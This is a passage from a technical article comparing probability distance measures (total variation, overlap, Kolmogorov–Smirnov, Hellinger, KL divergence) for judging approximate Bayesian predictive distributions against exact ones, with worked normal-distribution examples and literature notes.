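$$\mathbb E_P L_{a_G}\le\mathbb E_G L_{a_G}+\mathrm{TV}\le\mathbb E_G L_{a_P}+\mathrm{TV}\le\mathbb E_P L_{a_P}+2\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

The middle step holds because $a_G$ is at least as good as $a_P$ under $G$. So a forecaster who acts on $G$ loses at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}$ in expectation compared with one who acts on $P$. For the shifted predictive, this bound is 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual loss will often be far smaller, because many errors in the probabilities do not change which action is best.

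Neither bound holds for unbounded losses, such as squared forecast error and uncapped financial losses. For example, moving a probability of 0.001 by 1,000 units changes the mean by 1, although TV is at most 0.001.

The bound on averages also connects the forecasts to the posteriors behind them. For a fixed event $B$, the model's probability $P(B\mid\theta,y)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $\theta$. Both predictives average this same number, one over the exact posterior and the other over the substitute $q$. The bound then applies with $\theta$ in the role of the outcome, and it follows that the predictives are never further apart in TV than the posteriors. Frazier and colleagues prove a slightly weaker inequality,

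$$|G(B)-P(B)|\le\int P(B\mid\theta,y)\,\bigl|q(\theta)-p(\theta\mid y)\bigr|\,d\theta ,$$

whose right-hand side can be as large as twice the TV between the posteriors.

| Approximation | TV between posteriors | TV between predictives |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.248 | 0.080 |
| Over-dispersed | 0.386 | 0.088 |

Averaging over the noise in the next observation removes two thirds of the distance in one case and more than three quarters in the other. A small TV between posteriors therefore makes $G$ safe in the sense of the two guarantees, but a large TV does not imply that the forecasts are far apart.

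### Errors of distance

TV does not depend on how far the misplaced probability has moved. If $G$ moves a narrow lump containing 5% of the probability clear of its old position, TV is 0.05 whether the lump moves one unit or four, whereas $D$ is four times as large for the longer move. Between $N(0,1)$ and $N(10,1)$, TV is already 1 to five decimal places, so it can barely increase when the second mean moves to 20.

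As with $D$, whether this is a fault depends on how much the size of an error matters to the user. It is a serious fault in temperature forecasting, because TV is the same for an error of a tenth of a degree as for an error of ten degrees if the densities don't overlap in either case.

For an extreme case, take $P=N(0,1)$ and let $G$ be the same distribution with every value rounded to the nearest 0.01. The event "the value is a whole number of hundredths" has probability 1 under $G$ and 0 under $P$, so TV is 1, the largest possible value. But $D$ is only about 0.000002, and no forecaster would mind the difference. Rounding cannot cause this problem if $P$ and $G$ both average the same smooth conditional densities, but it can if someone accidentally compares a stored, rounded forecast with a continuous one.

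TV can also be large when two forecasts have the same marginal distribution for each outcome. Suppose $P$ treats the returns on two days as independent standard normal variables, and $G$ keeps the same marginals but gives the returns a correlation of 0.8. The overlap for each day separately is 1, but the probability that both returns have the same sign is 0.5 under $P$ and 0.795 under $G$. TV is at least as large as the difference in the probability of any event, so the joint TV is at least 0.295. A forecaster who needs the probability of two bad days in a row has to measure the distance between the joint distributions.

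### The largest gap between the CDFs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two CDFs. Like TV, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $G$ assign to the same event, but only over events of the form "at or below $x$" rather than all events. It therefore never exceeds TV, and it can be much smaller.

For the shifted predictive, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and TV are both 0.080, because the event whose probability differs most between the approximate and exact distributions is "below 0.1". For the over-dispersed predictive, that event is an interval in the middle, which no single threshold can isolate. The CDFs differ most at −1.09 and 1.09, where the gap is the excess probability in one tail, 0.044. TV counts both tails and is twice as large. The ranking changes here too. The shifted predictive is much worse than the over-dispersed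 one by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, but slightly better by TV. Since ABC tends to produce predictives that are too wide, a program that approximates the supremum in the definition of TV by scanning over thresholds will understate the typical error by about half.

Komaba, Johno and Nakamoto (2022), in *A novel statistical approach for two-sample testing based on the overlap coefficient*, connect the two distances by cutting the line into intervals. In each interval one takes the smaller of the two probabilities, adds these up over all the intervals, and moves the cut points until the sum is as small as possible. With one cut at $x$ the sum is

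$$\min\{F_P,F_G\}+\min\{1-F_P,\,1-F_G\}=1-|F_P-F_G| ,$$

with both CDFs evaluated at $x$, so its minimum is 1 minus the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If the densities cross a finite number of times and there is a cut for each crossing, the minimum is the overlap coefficient itself. For the over-dispersed predictive, the best single cut gives 0.956. Two cuts, at −1.09 and 1.09, give $0.137+0.637+0.137=0.912$ after rounding, which is the overlap.

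Komaba and colleagues turned the one-cut and two-cut versions into tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution. They compared the tests in simulations with samples of between 4 and 4,096 values, repeating each trial 20,000 times. The one-cut version is the Smirnov test. When one sample came from $N(0,1)$ and the other from $N(0,1.1^2)$, the two-cut test detected the difference more often than the one-cut test. When the second distribution was $N(0.2,1)$, the shifted predictive of the running example, the one-cut test did so more often. In both cases a classical test designed for that kind of difference did best, the $F$ test for variances and the Welch $t$ test for means. The two-cut test did best when the second distribution had the same mean and variance as $N(0,1)$ but a different shape, such as a triangle or a mixture of two normals. They leave the reason open. The number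 of crossings is probably a large part of it, since a second cut gains nothing when the densities cross once and gives chance differences between the samples more room to lower the sum.

### Where the overlap comes from

The overlap coefficient is older than approximate Bayesian forecasting and has been used in several fields under different names. Murray Weitzman used it at the US Census Bureau in 1970 to compare the incomes of Black and white families. *On Inference of Overlapping Coefficients in Two Inverse Lomax Populations* (2019) still names the integral of the minimum after him, and also covers Matusita's measure, which is related to the Hellinger distance. In 1989 Henry Inman and Edwin Bradley proposed the coefficient as a general measure of agreement between probability distributions and worked out how to estimate it for two normal densities. *Overlap Coefficients Based on Kullback-Leibler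 Divergence* (2017), which covers estimation for exponential distributions, mentions that ecologists use overlap coefficients to describe how much two species share resources.

*Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling* (2026) is closer to the present use. (A Markov random field models a network of variables that influence their neighbours.) The paper uses the unsquared overlap to measure how well several approximate posteriors match a reference posterior, both for each parameter alone and for the joint distribution of pairs of parameters.

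Frazier and colleagues square the integral and refer the reader to Blomstedt and Corander's *Posterior Predictive Comparisons for the Two-sample Problem* (2015). Blomstedt and Corander consider whether two samples come from the same distribution. The usual Bayesian method is a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if the samples share a distribution with how probable they are if the samples do not. Blomstedt and Corander instead form a predictive distribution from each sample and compare the two. They argue that this approach is robust to the choice of prior and works with improper priors, which do not integrate to 1 and cause trouble for Bayes factors.

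Frazier and colleagues do not justify the square in their formula, and nothing in the comparison of $P$ with $G$ seems to require it. Elsewhere in the literature, the measure from Blomstedt and Corander is called predictive agreement and is defined as the integral of the minimum, without a square, so the square may be Frazier and colleagues' own addition.

### Squares and factors of two

The squared overlap is $(1-\mathrm{TV})^2$, so TV determines it exactly, and the two always rank approximations in the same order. The four measures that Frazier and colleagues report are therefore effectively three. When their plots show TV falling and the overlap rising as the sample grows, the overlap plot adds no independent evidence.

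Squaring does change how the numbers look. The shortfall from 1 becomes

$$1-(1-\mathrm{TV})^2=2\,\mathrm{TV}-\mathrm{TV}^2 ,$$

which is nearly $2\,\mathrm{TV}$ when TV is small. An overlap of 0.99 turns into 0.98, and 0.95 turns into about 0.90. A reader who takes the squared overlap for the share of probability in common will think the two forecasts are almost twice as far apart as they are. At the other end of the scale, squaring pushes poor approximations together, so that overlaps of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.09 and 0.01.

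Another common source of confusion is that some authors omit the factor ½ and define total variation as $\int|p-g|\,dx$, which runs from 0 to 2. When the distance is small, subtracting this quantity from 1 gives almost the same result as squaring the overlap, so the two are easy to mistake for each other.

| Approximation | TV | Overlap | Squared overlap | $1-\int\lvert p-g\rvert\,dx$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
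| Shifted, $N(0.2,1)$ | 0.080 | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.841 |
| Over-dispersed, $N(0,1.2^2)$ | 0.088 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.824 |

Frazier and colleagues mix the two conventions. They define TV as the supremum over events, which cannot exceed 1, but their appendix gives its range as 0 to 2. The slip does not affect their proof that the predictives merge, meaning that TV goes to zero as the sample grows, because a quantity that converges to zero still does so when multiplied by two. It does matter when reading values off a plot, because 0.08 on a scale that ends at 1 is twice as large an error as 0.08 on a scale that ends at 2.

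The identity also gives a quick check on published or home-made calculations. For a single pair of predictives, the square root of the squared overlap plus TV must equal 1. If the sum is clearly below 1, the program may have computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance in place of TV, and if it is clearly above 1, someone has probably left out the ½. For the over-dispersed predictive the first mistake gives 0.956 and the second 1.088. Averages need a little more care. Frazier and colleagues average each measure over 100 simulated data sets, and if the squaring comes before the averaging, then

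$$\text{mean of }(1-\mathrm{TV})^2=(1-\text{mean TV})^2+\text{variance of TV}.$$

The mean squared overlap thus depends on how much TV varies across data sets, as well as on its average. The effect is usually tiny. If TV averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the mean squared overlap is 0.9029, compared with 0.9025 if TV did not vary.

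## The Hellinger distance

Total variation limits the absolute error in a probability, which is a weak guarantee for events that are rare to begin with. The Hellinger distance gives errors on rare events more weight, because it compares the square roots of the two densities:

$$H(P,G)=\Bigl(\tfrac12\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{g(x)}\bigr)^2dx\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

Both densities integrate to 1, so multiplying out the square gives a simpler formula:

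$$H^2=\tfrac12\int p\,dx+\tfrac12\int g\,dx-\int\sqrt{p\,g}\,dx=1-\int\sqrt{p\,g}\,dx .$$

The last integral is the Bhattacharyya coefficient. It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no outcomes in common, so $H$ runs from 0 to 1. Like TV, $H$ has no units and does not depend on how far the misplaced probability has moved.

The Bhattacharyya coefficient is easy to confuse with the overlap coefficient, since both measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap coefficient integrates the lower of the two densities at each point, while the Bhattacharyya coefficient integrates their geometric mean, which is never less than the lower density. For the shifted predictive, the overlap is 0.920 and the Bhattacharyya coefficient is 0.995, so the two forecasts share 92% of their probability, not 99.5%.

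### Two normal distributions

For normal distributions with means $\delta$ apart and standard deviations $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_G$,

$$H^2=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_P\sigma_G}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_G^2}}\;\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\delta^2}{4(\sigma_P^2+\sigma_G^2)}\Bigr).$$

| Approximation | Bhattacharyya coefficient | $H^2$ | $H$ | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted, $N(0.2,1)$ | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.071 | 0.080 |
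| Over-dispersed, $N(0,1.2^2)$ | 0.9918 | 0.0082 | 0.091 | 0.088 |

Settimi, Smith and Gargoum (2013), in *Approximate Learning in Complex Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, give the same formula for the square of the Bhattacharyya coefficient, so getting the coefficient from it takes an extra square root. They prefer $H$ to TV partly because $H^2$ has a closed form for most standard families of distributions. This helps less with predictive distributions, which are usually averages over many parameter values and seldom belong to a standard family.

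### Rare events

Suppose the forecast is for a binary event, and $G$ gives it a probability 0.01 higher than $P$ does. TV is 0.01 whatever probability $P$ gives, but $H$ depends on that probability.

| Probability under $P$ | Probability under $G$ | TV | $H^2$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00013 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00087 | 0.030 |
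| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00501 | 0.071 |

The square root function is steep near zero and much flatter at larger values. Increasing a probability from 0 to 0.01 raises its square root from 0 to 0.1, but increasing it from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the root only from 0.707 to 0.714. A forecast that gives a 1% chance to an impossible event therefore has the same Hellinger distance from $P$ as the shifted predictive, although its TV is only an eighth as large.

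Kazemi and Jog (2026), in *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model*, use a handy rule for such two-outcome forecasts. If the probabilities are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and at least one of them is no more than ½, then $H^2$ equals

$$\frac{(\alpha-\beta)^2}{\max\{\alpha,\beta\}}$$

up to a constant factor. In the four rows above that factor lies between about 0.15 and 0.5. Dividing by the larger probability is what makes the same absolute error count for more when the event is rare.

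For the over-dispersed predictive, the tails beyond ±2 contribute 66% of $H^2$, compared with 28% of TV and 8% of $D$. $H$ is therefore probably the best of the four measures for detecting the excess width typical of ABC.

Even so, a small $H$ does not guarantee small relative errors. Doubling a small probability $q$ adds only about $0.086\,q$ to $H^2$. If $G$ doubles a one-in-a-million risk and is otherwise correct, $H$ is 0.0003, and the error is too small to see on a plot.

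### Averages of unbounded quantities

TV limits the error in an expected loss only if the loss itself has limits. $H$ also works for many losses without them. Let $f$ be any function of the outcome whose square has a finite mean under both distributions. Writing $p-g$ as $(\sqrt p-\sqrt g)(\sqrt p+\sqrt g)$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that *Data Assimilation* (2015), a textbook on combining models with observations, offers as its main reason for introducing $H$:

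$$\bigl|\mathbb E_P f-\mathbb E_G f\bigr|\le 2\,\bigl(\mathbb E_P f^2+\mathbb E_G f^2\bigr)^{1/2}H(P,G).$$

The bound is 0.202 for the mean of the shifted predictive, where the actual error is 0.2, and 0.55 for the mean square of the over-dispersed one, where the actual error is 0.44. With TV in place of $H$, the guarantee is only of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{TV}}$, and the textbook notes that this cannot be improved without a stronger condition on $f$.

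The bound depends on the mean squares under $P$ and $G$ as well as on $H$. A forecaster who has only $G$ does not know the mean square under $P$, which may be infinite for heavy-tailed financial returns.

### Adding up errors

An approximate forecast often involves several successive approximations. Because $H$ satisfies the triangle inequality, a forecaster can bound the total error by adding the distances for the individual steps. For example, the distance from $N(0,1)$ to $N(0.2,1)$ is 0.071, and the distance from $N(0.2,1)$ to $N(0.2,1.2^2)$ is 0.091, so the distance from $N(0,1)$ to $N(0.2,1.2^2)$ is at most 0.161. Its actual value is 0.111.

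Gibbs and Su (2002) point out in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that $H^2$ is not a metric (nor is $D$), so the addition has to use $H$. TV is also a metric, so the advantage of $H$ here is over the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Frazier and colleagues also use $H$ in their proof that the exact and approximate predictives merge.

Settimi, Smith and Gargoum used this kind of addition to monitor a system that forecasts the spread of radioactive gas after a nuclear accident. Their measurements were counts, for which exact Bayesian updating was too slow, so they replaced each awkward distribution with a normal one that allows fast algebraic updates. They bounded the distance to the exact posterior by splitting it into steps. Even with rather crude bounds, they found that the approximations together could distort a probability forecast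 by at most 0.01. The approximation could be poor when counts were small or the data conflicted with the model, but small counts mattered little because the users cared about places with high contamination.

### Many forecasts at once

Suppose a forecaster issues forecasts for $n$ independent quantities. The joint density is the product of the individual densities, the square root of a product is the product of the square roots, and the integral then splits into $n$ separate integrals. The Bhattacharyya coefficients therefore multiply. If every forecast has the same $H$,

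$$1-H_n^2=(1-H^2)^n ,$$

where $H_n$ is the distance between the joint forecasts.

| Number of forecasts | $H_n$, shifted | $H_n$, over-dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.221 | 0.282 |
| 100 | 0.627 | 0.750 |
| 400 | 0.930 | 0.981 |

When the forecasts differ in quality, one multiplies their separate coefficients instead. Gibbs and Su also show that the joint $H^2$ is at most the sum of the individual $H^2$ values. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) states the same product rule for $\int p^{\lambda}g^{1-\lambda}dx$ with any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The Hellinger coefficient is the case $\lambda=\tfrac12$, which treats $P$ and $G$ alike.

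TV has no such rule, because the TV of one forecast does not determine the TV of many. In the earlier two-outcome forecasts, moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 and moving it from 0 to 0.01 both give a TV of 0.01. Over 100 independent trials, the joint TV is about 0.08 in the first case but 0.63 in the second, since an event that is impossible under $P$ has a 63% chance of happening at least once under $G$. The single-trial values of $H$, 0.007 and 0.071, already differ by a factor of ten.

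*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) uses the Hellinger distance for this reason. A statistician needs $1/H^2$ independent observations, up to a constant factor, to tell which of two known distributions produced them, if the two error probabilities must add up to at most 1/10. For the shifted predictive, $1/H^2$ is about 200 and the exact number needed is 271. For the probabilities 0.50 and 0.51, the rule gives 20,000 and a normal approximation gives about 27,000.

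The product rule fails if the forecasts share an uncertain parameter, as forecasts for successive days usually do. In the running example, all 100 observations in a joint forecast share one draw of the mean $\theta$. The joint $H$ for the shifted approximation is then 0.212, rather than the 0.627 given by the product rule. Adding more observations cannot raise it above 0.221, the Hellinger distance between the two posteriors.

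### Small changes in a parameter

Fisher information measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby values of a parameter. For one observation with density $p_\theta$ it is

$$I(\theta)=\int\Bigl(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p_\theta(x)\Bigr)^2p_\theta(x)\,dx .$$

If $G$ differs from $P$ only because its parameter is off by a small amount $\Delta$, Fisher information determines $H$. The square root of the density changes by about $\tfrac12\Delta\,\sqrt{p_\theta}\;\partial\log p_\theta/\partial\theta$. Squaring this, integrating it and halving the result gives

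$$H^2\approx\frac{\Delta^2 I(\theta)}{8}.$$

For the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, $I=1$, so a shift of 0.2 gives $H^2\approx 0.04/8=0.005$. The exact value is 0.00499. For a two-outcome forecast, $I=1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is 4 at a probability of 0.50 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. This also shows why $H$ is so sensitive to rare events.

The derivation requires a square-root density that changes smoothly with the parameter, a property that *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls Hellinger differentiability. *Approximate Information Tests on Statistical Submanifolds* (2019) expresses the link geometrically by representing each density as $2\sqrt p$, which turns Fisher information into an ordinary inner product with the same formula at every distribution. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) derives the factor 1/8 without assuming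 normality. It measures the Hellinger distance $H$ from a distribution to the nearest one that satisfies a hypothesis about the mean. For a small violation $\delta$ of the hypothesis in a regular model with finite variance $\sigma^2$, this gives $H^2\approx\delta^2/(8\sigma^2)$.

The rule fails for models whose densities have endpoints that move with the parameter. If $P$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and $G$ is the same distribution shifted by $\Delta$, their densities overlap on an interval of length $1-\Delta$, so $H^2=\Delta$ exactly. A shift of 0.01 then gives $H=0.1$, whereas the same shift of a standard normal distribution gives only 0.0035. *On optimal designs for non-regular models* (2018) studies such cases and replaces the exponent 2 in $\Delta^2$ with an index that depends on the shape of the density at its endpoint.

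### Approximating leave-one-out predictions

A recent application uses most of these properties together. Leave-one-out cross-validation checks a Bayesian model by predicting each observation from all the others. Done exactly, it requires a separate posterior for every observation left out. Montcho and Filippone (2026), in *Predictive-Context LOO*, fit the model only once and let a pretrained neural network make the predictions:

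1. Draw a parameter value from the posterior given all the data.
2. Simulate artificial responses for the observations that are not being predicted.
3. Give these to the network as examples, and obtain its predictive density for the observation left out.
4. Repeat with new draws and average the densities.

The network, TabICL, predicts from tables of examples without retraining. The method would reproduce the exact leave-one-out predictive if the simulations came from the posterior computed without observation $i$ and the network made perfect Bayesian predictions. Neither condition holds in practice, so the method has two sources of error.

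The deletion influence $V_i$ measures how much observation $i$ changes the posterior. It is the variance of that observation's likelihood under the posterior without it, divided by the squared mean. The learner compatibility $C_i$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal Bayesian prediction to the network's prediction, so despite its name, smaller is better. Each source moves the predictive by a Hellinger distance of at most $\sqrt{V_i/2}$ or $\sqrt{C_i/2}$. The triangle inequality then gives

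$$H\le\sqrt{V_i/2}+\sqrt{C_i/2},\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad H^2\le V_i+C_i .$$

With $V_i=0.01$ and $C_i=0.04$, for example, $H$ is at most 0.212. If $V_i+C_i$ exceeds 1, the second bound is useless, because $H^2$ never does.

Theory predicts that $V_i$ falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ in regular models, where $n$ is the number of observations. Montcho and Filippone tested this on 30 observations from a data set whose size they increased from 5,000 to 463,715. The average slope on logarithmic scales was −1.044 (95% interval −1.079 to −1.009), close to the predicted −1. The error in the log predictive density did not fall as fast. They kept the number of examples for the network at 500, and $C_i$ stayed roughly stable in a check on five of the observations. More data reduces the error from reusing one posterior but does not improve the network's predictions.

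The practical results are weaker than the theoretical ones. On 1,000 German credit records, the mean absolute error in the log predictive density was 0.089, against 0.002 for PSIS-LOO, an established method that reweights draws from the full posterior. On a sample of California housing data, it was 0.064 against 0.00023. The bound on the Hellinger distance does not limit these errors, because a small $H$ allows a large error in the log density wherever the density itself is small.

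Montcho and Filippone also state that their bound carries over to TV because $H^2\le\mathrm{TV}$. However, an upper bound on $H^2$ does not bound TV, which is the larger quantity. Using $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt2\,H$ instead gives the weaker bound $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{2(V_i+C_i)}$.

### Four conventions

Definitions of the Hellinger distance differ in whether they include the factor ½ and whether they take the square root, so the same pair of forecasts can have four different Hellinger values.

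| Quantity reported | Range | Shifted | Over-dispersed | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ½, root taken | 0 to 1 | 0.071 | 0.091 | Frazier and colleagues, Settimi and colleagues |
| Without ½, root taken | 0 to $\sqrt2$ | 0.100 | 0.128 | Gibbs and Su |
| With ½, squared | 0 to 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0082 | Kazemi and Jog |
| Without ½, squared | 0 to 2 | 0.0100 | 0.0165 | Vallinayagam and colleagues |

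Varun Jog co-wrote both 2026 papers on hypothesis testing, but one includes the ½ and the other omits it. Omitting the ½ also changes the constants in formulas. *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024), for example, has 1/4 where the Fisher information rule above has 1/8. The range alone does not identify the convention, because $H$ and $H^2$ both run from 0 to 1 when the ½ is included. A safer check is to run the program on $N(0,1)$ and $N(0.2,1)$ and compare the result with the table.

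## How the measures bound one another and where they disagree

The Hellinger distance and total variation can put two approximations in different orders, but neither can go to zero without the other, because

$$H^2\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;H\sqrt{2-H^2}.$$

Total variation and Hellinger distance bound each other, but the integrated squared CDF difference $D$ has no such mutual bounds with either, which explains most of the disagreements among the four measures.

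### Hellinger distance and total variation

Both inequalities start from the factorisation

$$|p-g|=\bigl|\sqrt p-\sqrt g\bigr|\,\bigl(\sqrt p+\sqrt g\bigr).$$

The difference between two non-negative numbers never exceeds their sum, so $(\sqrt p-\sqrt g)^2\le|p-g|$ at every point. Integrating and halving gives $H^2\le\mathrm{TV}$. For the upper bound, one applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the two factors:

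$$\mathrm{TV}\le\tfrac12\Bigl(\int(\sqrt p-\sqrt g)^2dx\Bigr)^{1/2}\Bigl(\int(\sqrt p+\sqrt g)^2dx\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

The first integral is $2H^2$. The second is $2+2\int\sqrt{pg}\,dx=4-2H^2$, and the product simplifies to $H\sqrt{2-H^2}$.

Gibbs and Su collected bounds between ten probability metrics in a diagram. In the scaling used here, their upper bound on TV is the simpler $\sqrt2\,H$. The sharper bound, $H\sqrt{2-H^2}$, appears in *Lower bounds for the minimax risk using f-divergences and applications* (2010), which notes that people usually attribute it to Le Cam. According to *Sharp Inequalities for f-divergences* (2013), no better upper bound on TV in terms of $H$ alone is possible. For example, if $P$ gives one of two outcomes probability 0.6 and $G$ gives it 0.4, TV and $H\sqrt{2-H^2}$ both equal 0.2. The lower bound, $H^2$, is just as tight, since shifting a uniform density on $[0,1]$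 by 0.01 makes both $H^2$ and TV equal to 0.01.

A TV of 0.01 is therefore compatible with any $H$ from 0.007 to 0.1. The two go to zero together, but possibly at different rates: if TV falls like $1/T$, $H$ may fall only like $1/\sqrt T$. Frazier and colleagues prove that TV between the exact and approximate predictives vanishes, which implies that $H$ vanishes and the squared overlap goes to 1, but the result for $D$ requires one more condition.

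### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P$ to $G$ is the average log ratio of the densities under $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,G)=\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\,dx .$$

Frazier and colleagues do not use it as one of their four measures, but it turns up throughout the literature on approximation, and it equals the expected loss under the log score from issuing $G$ when outcomes follow $P$. Pinsker's inequality ties it to TV:

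$$\mathrm{TV}(P,G)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,G)} .$$

To prove it, one reduces the forecast to a single yes-or-no event, the set $B^*$ where $p$ exceeds $g$. Merging outcomes in this way never raises the divergence, and it leaves TV unchanged. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the probabilities of $B^*$ under $P$ and $G$. As a function of $\beta$, the two-outcome divergence is zero at $\beta=\alpha$ and has slope

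$$\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\beta(1-\beta)} .$$

Since $\beta(1-\beta)$ is at most ¼, the slope is at least $4|\beta-\alpha|$ in size. Integrating from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ shows that the divergence is at least $2(\beta-\alpha)^2 = 2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$, so TV is at most the square root of half the divergence. This bound is 0.100 for the shifted predictive, whose TV is 0.080, and 0.122 for the over-dispersed one, whose TV is 0.088.

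Gibbs and Su also list a bound that becomes $2H^2\le\mathrm{KL}$ in the scaling used here. *Sharp Inequalities for f-divergences* shows that, for some combinations of limits on $H$ and KL, using both limits jointly gives a strictly better bound on TV than the smaller of the two separate bounds.

Neither TV nor $H$ gives an upper bound on KL. If $P$ gives an event a probability of 1% and $G$ rules it out, KL is infinite, even if TV is only 0.01 and $H$ only 0.071. KL can also be infinite when $G$ rules out no events. This happens if $P$ is a Student $t$ distribution with two degrees of freedom and $G$ is normal, because $\log g$ falls like $-x^2$ and $P$ has infinite variance. KL is also asymmetric. For the over-dispersed predictive it is 0.030 from $P$ to $G$ and 0.038 from $G$ to $P$.

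TV depends only on how much probability is misplaced, while KL and $H$ also depend on how it is divided among outcomes. Gibbs and Su illustrate this with ten outcomes and a uniform $P$. One approximation puts 0.6 on a single outcome and 0.1 on each of four others, and another puts 0.2 on each of five. TV is 0.5 for both. The KL divergence from the approximation to $P$ is 1.075 for the first and 0.693 for the second, and the corresponding values of $H$ are 0.60 and 0.54.

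### Ripples in the density

$D$ can be tiny while TV and $H$ are large. Let $P$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let $G$ have the density

$$g(x)=1+\sin(2\pi kx),\qquad 0\le x\le1,$$

for a whole number $k$. The density of $G$ ripples $k$ times around that of $P$. TV is half the average of $|\sin|$, which is $1/\pi\approx0.318$ for every $k$. But the CDFs differ only by

$$F_G(x)-F_P(x)=\frac{1-\cos(2\pi kx)}{2\pi k},$$

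because each upward ripple cancels against the next downward one. Squaring and integrating gives $D=3/(8\pi^2k^2)$.

| Ripples $k$ | TV | $H$ | Squared density difference | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.316 | 0.5 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.316 | 0.5 | 0.00038 |
| 100 | 0.318 | 0.316 | 0.5 | 0.0000038 |

At $k=100$ the two forecasts give almost the same probability of falling below any threshold. Yet the event "the sine is positive", a set of 100 narrow intervals, has probability 0.5 under $P$ and 0.818 under $G$. The table also shows that the reading of equation (17) in Frazier and colleagues' paper matters a lot, since the squared density difference does not fall at all as $k$ grows.

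Waghmare and Ziegel give a representation that explains the $1/k^2$. It breaks the difference between two distributions into waves of different frequencies, and each wave's weight in $D$ is inversely proportional to the square of its frequency.

If $G$ averages smooth forecast densities over a faulty posterior, the noise in the next observation smooths such ripples away. In the running example, a ripple in the posterior with a wavelength of 1 would reach the predictive at about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ of its original height. For models of this kind, a falling $D$ probably means a falling TV. It need not when a discrete distribution approximates a continuous one. Gibbs and Su mention the standardised binomial distribution, whose CDF converges to that of the normal distribution as the number of trials grows. The TV between the two is 1 for any number of trials, as it was for the rounded normal distribution.

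They also describe a random walk on a circle of $p$ points that doubles its position at each step and adds a small random amount. For certain values of $p$, TV from the uniform distribution stays near 1 for many steps and then drops abruptly. A metric that compares only the probabilities of intervals decays steadily from the start, because the walk spreads around the circle long before it can reach most of the individual points. A plot of TV alone would show no progress for most of the run.

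### Probability moved a long way

The opposite disagreement, a small TV with a large $D$, requires mass to move a long way. Moving a small mass $\varepsilon$ a distance $d$ gives a TV of about $\varepsilon$ but a $D$ of about $\varepsilon^2d$, so if $d$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ while $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $D$ stays fixed while TV goes to zero.

| Mass moved | Distance | TV | Area metric | $D$ |
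|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |

On a bounded range this cannot happen. Krüger and colleagues note that if both distributions lie in an interval of length $\ell$, then

$$D\le\int|F_P-F_G|\,dx\le\ell\cdot\mathrm{TV}\le\ell\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

One can do better for small distances. The gap between the CDFs never exceeds TV at any point, so $D\le\ell\cdot\mathrm{TV}^2$.

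Returns and temperatures have no strict limits, but limited spread is enough. Suppose the mean square of the outcome is at most $M$ under both distributions. Then the probability beyond any distance $x$ from zero is at most $M/x^2$. Using the TV bound on the gap between $-r$ and $r$ and the tail bound outside gives

$$D\le 2r\,\mathrm{TV}^2+\frac{2M^2}{3r^3},$$

and the best choice, $r=\sqrt{M/\mathrm{TV}}$, turns this into

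$$D\le\tfrac83\sqrt M\;\mathrm{TV}^{3/2}.$$

So if the predictives merge and their mean squares stay below a fixed limit as the sample grows, $D$ also goes to zero. In the table above, the mean square grows from 1,000 to a billion, so the bound does not guarantee that $D$ goes to zero. In practice, the mean squares could fail to stay below a fixed limit in heavy-tailed return models.

### The running example under every measure

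| Measure | Shifted, $N(0.2,1)$ | Over-dispersed, $N(0,1.2^2)$ | Worse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated squared CDF difference, $D$ | 0.0113 | 0.0051 | shift |
| Area metric | 0.200 | 0.160 | shift |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.080 | 0.044 | shift |
| Total variation | 0.080 | 0.088 | spread |
| Squared overlap (1 is best) | 0.847 | 0.832 | spread |
| Hellinger distance | 0.071 | 0.091 | spread |
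| KL divergence from $P$ to $G$ | 0.020 | 0.030 | spread |

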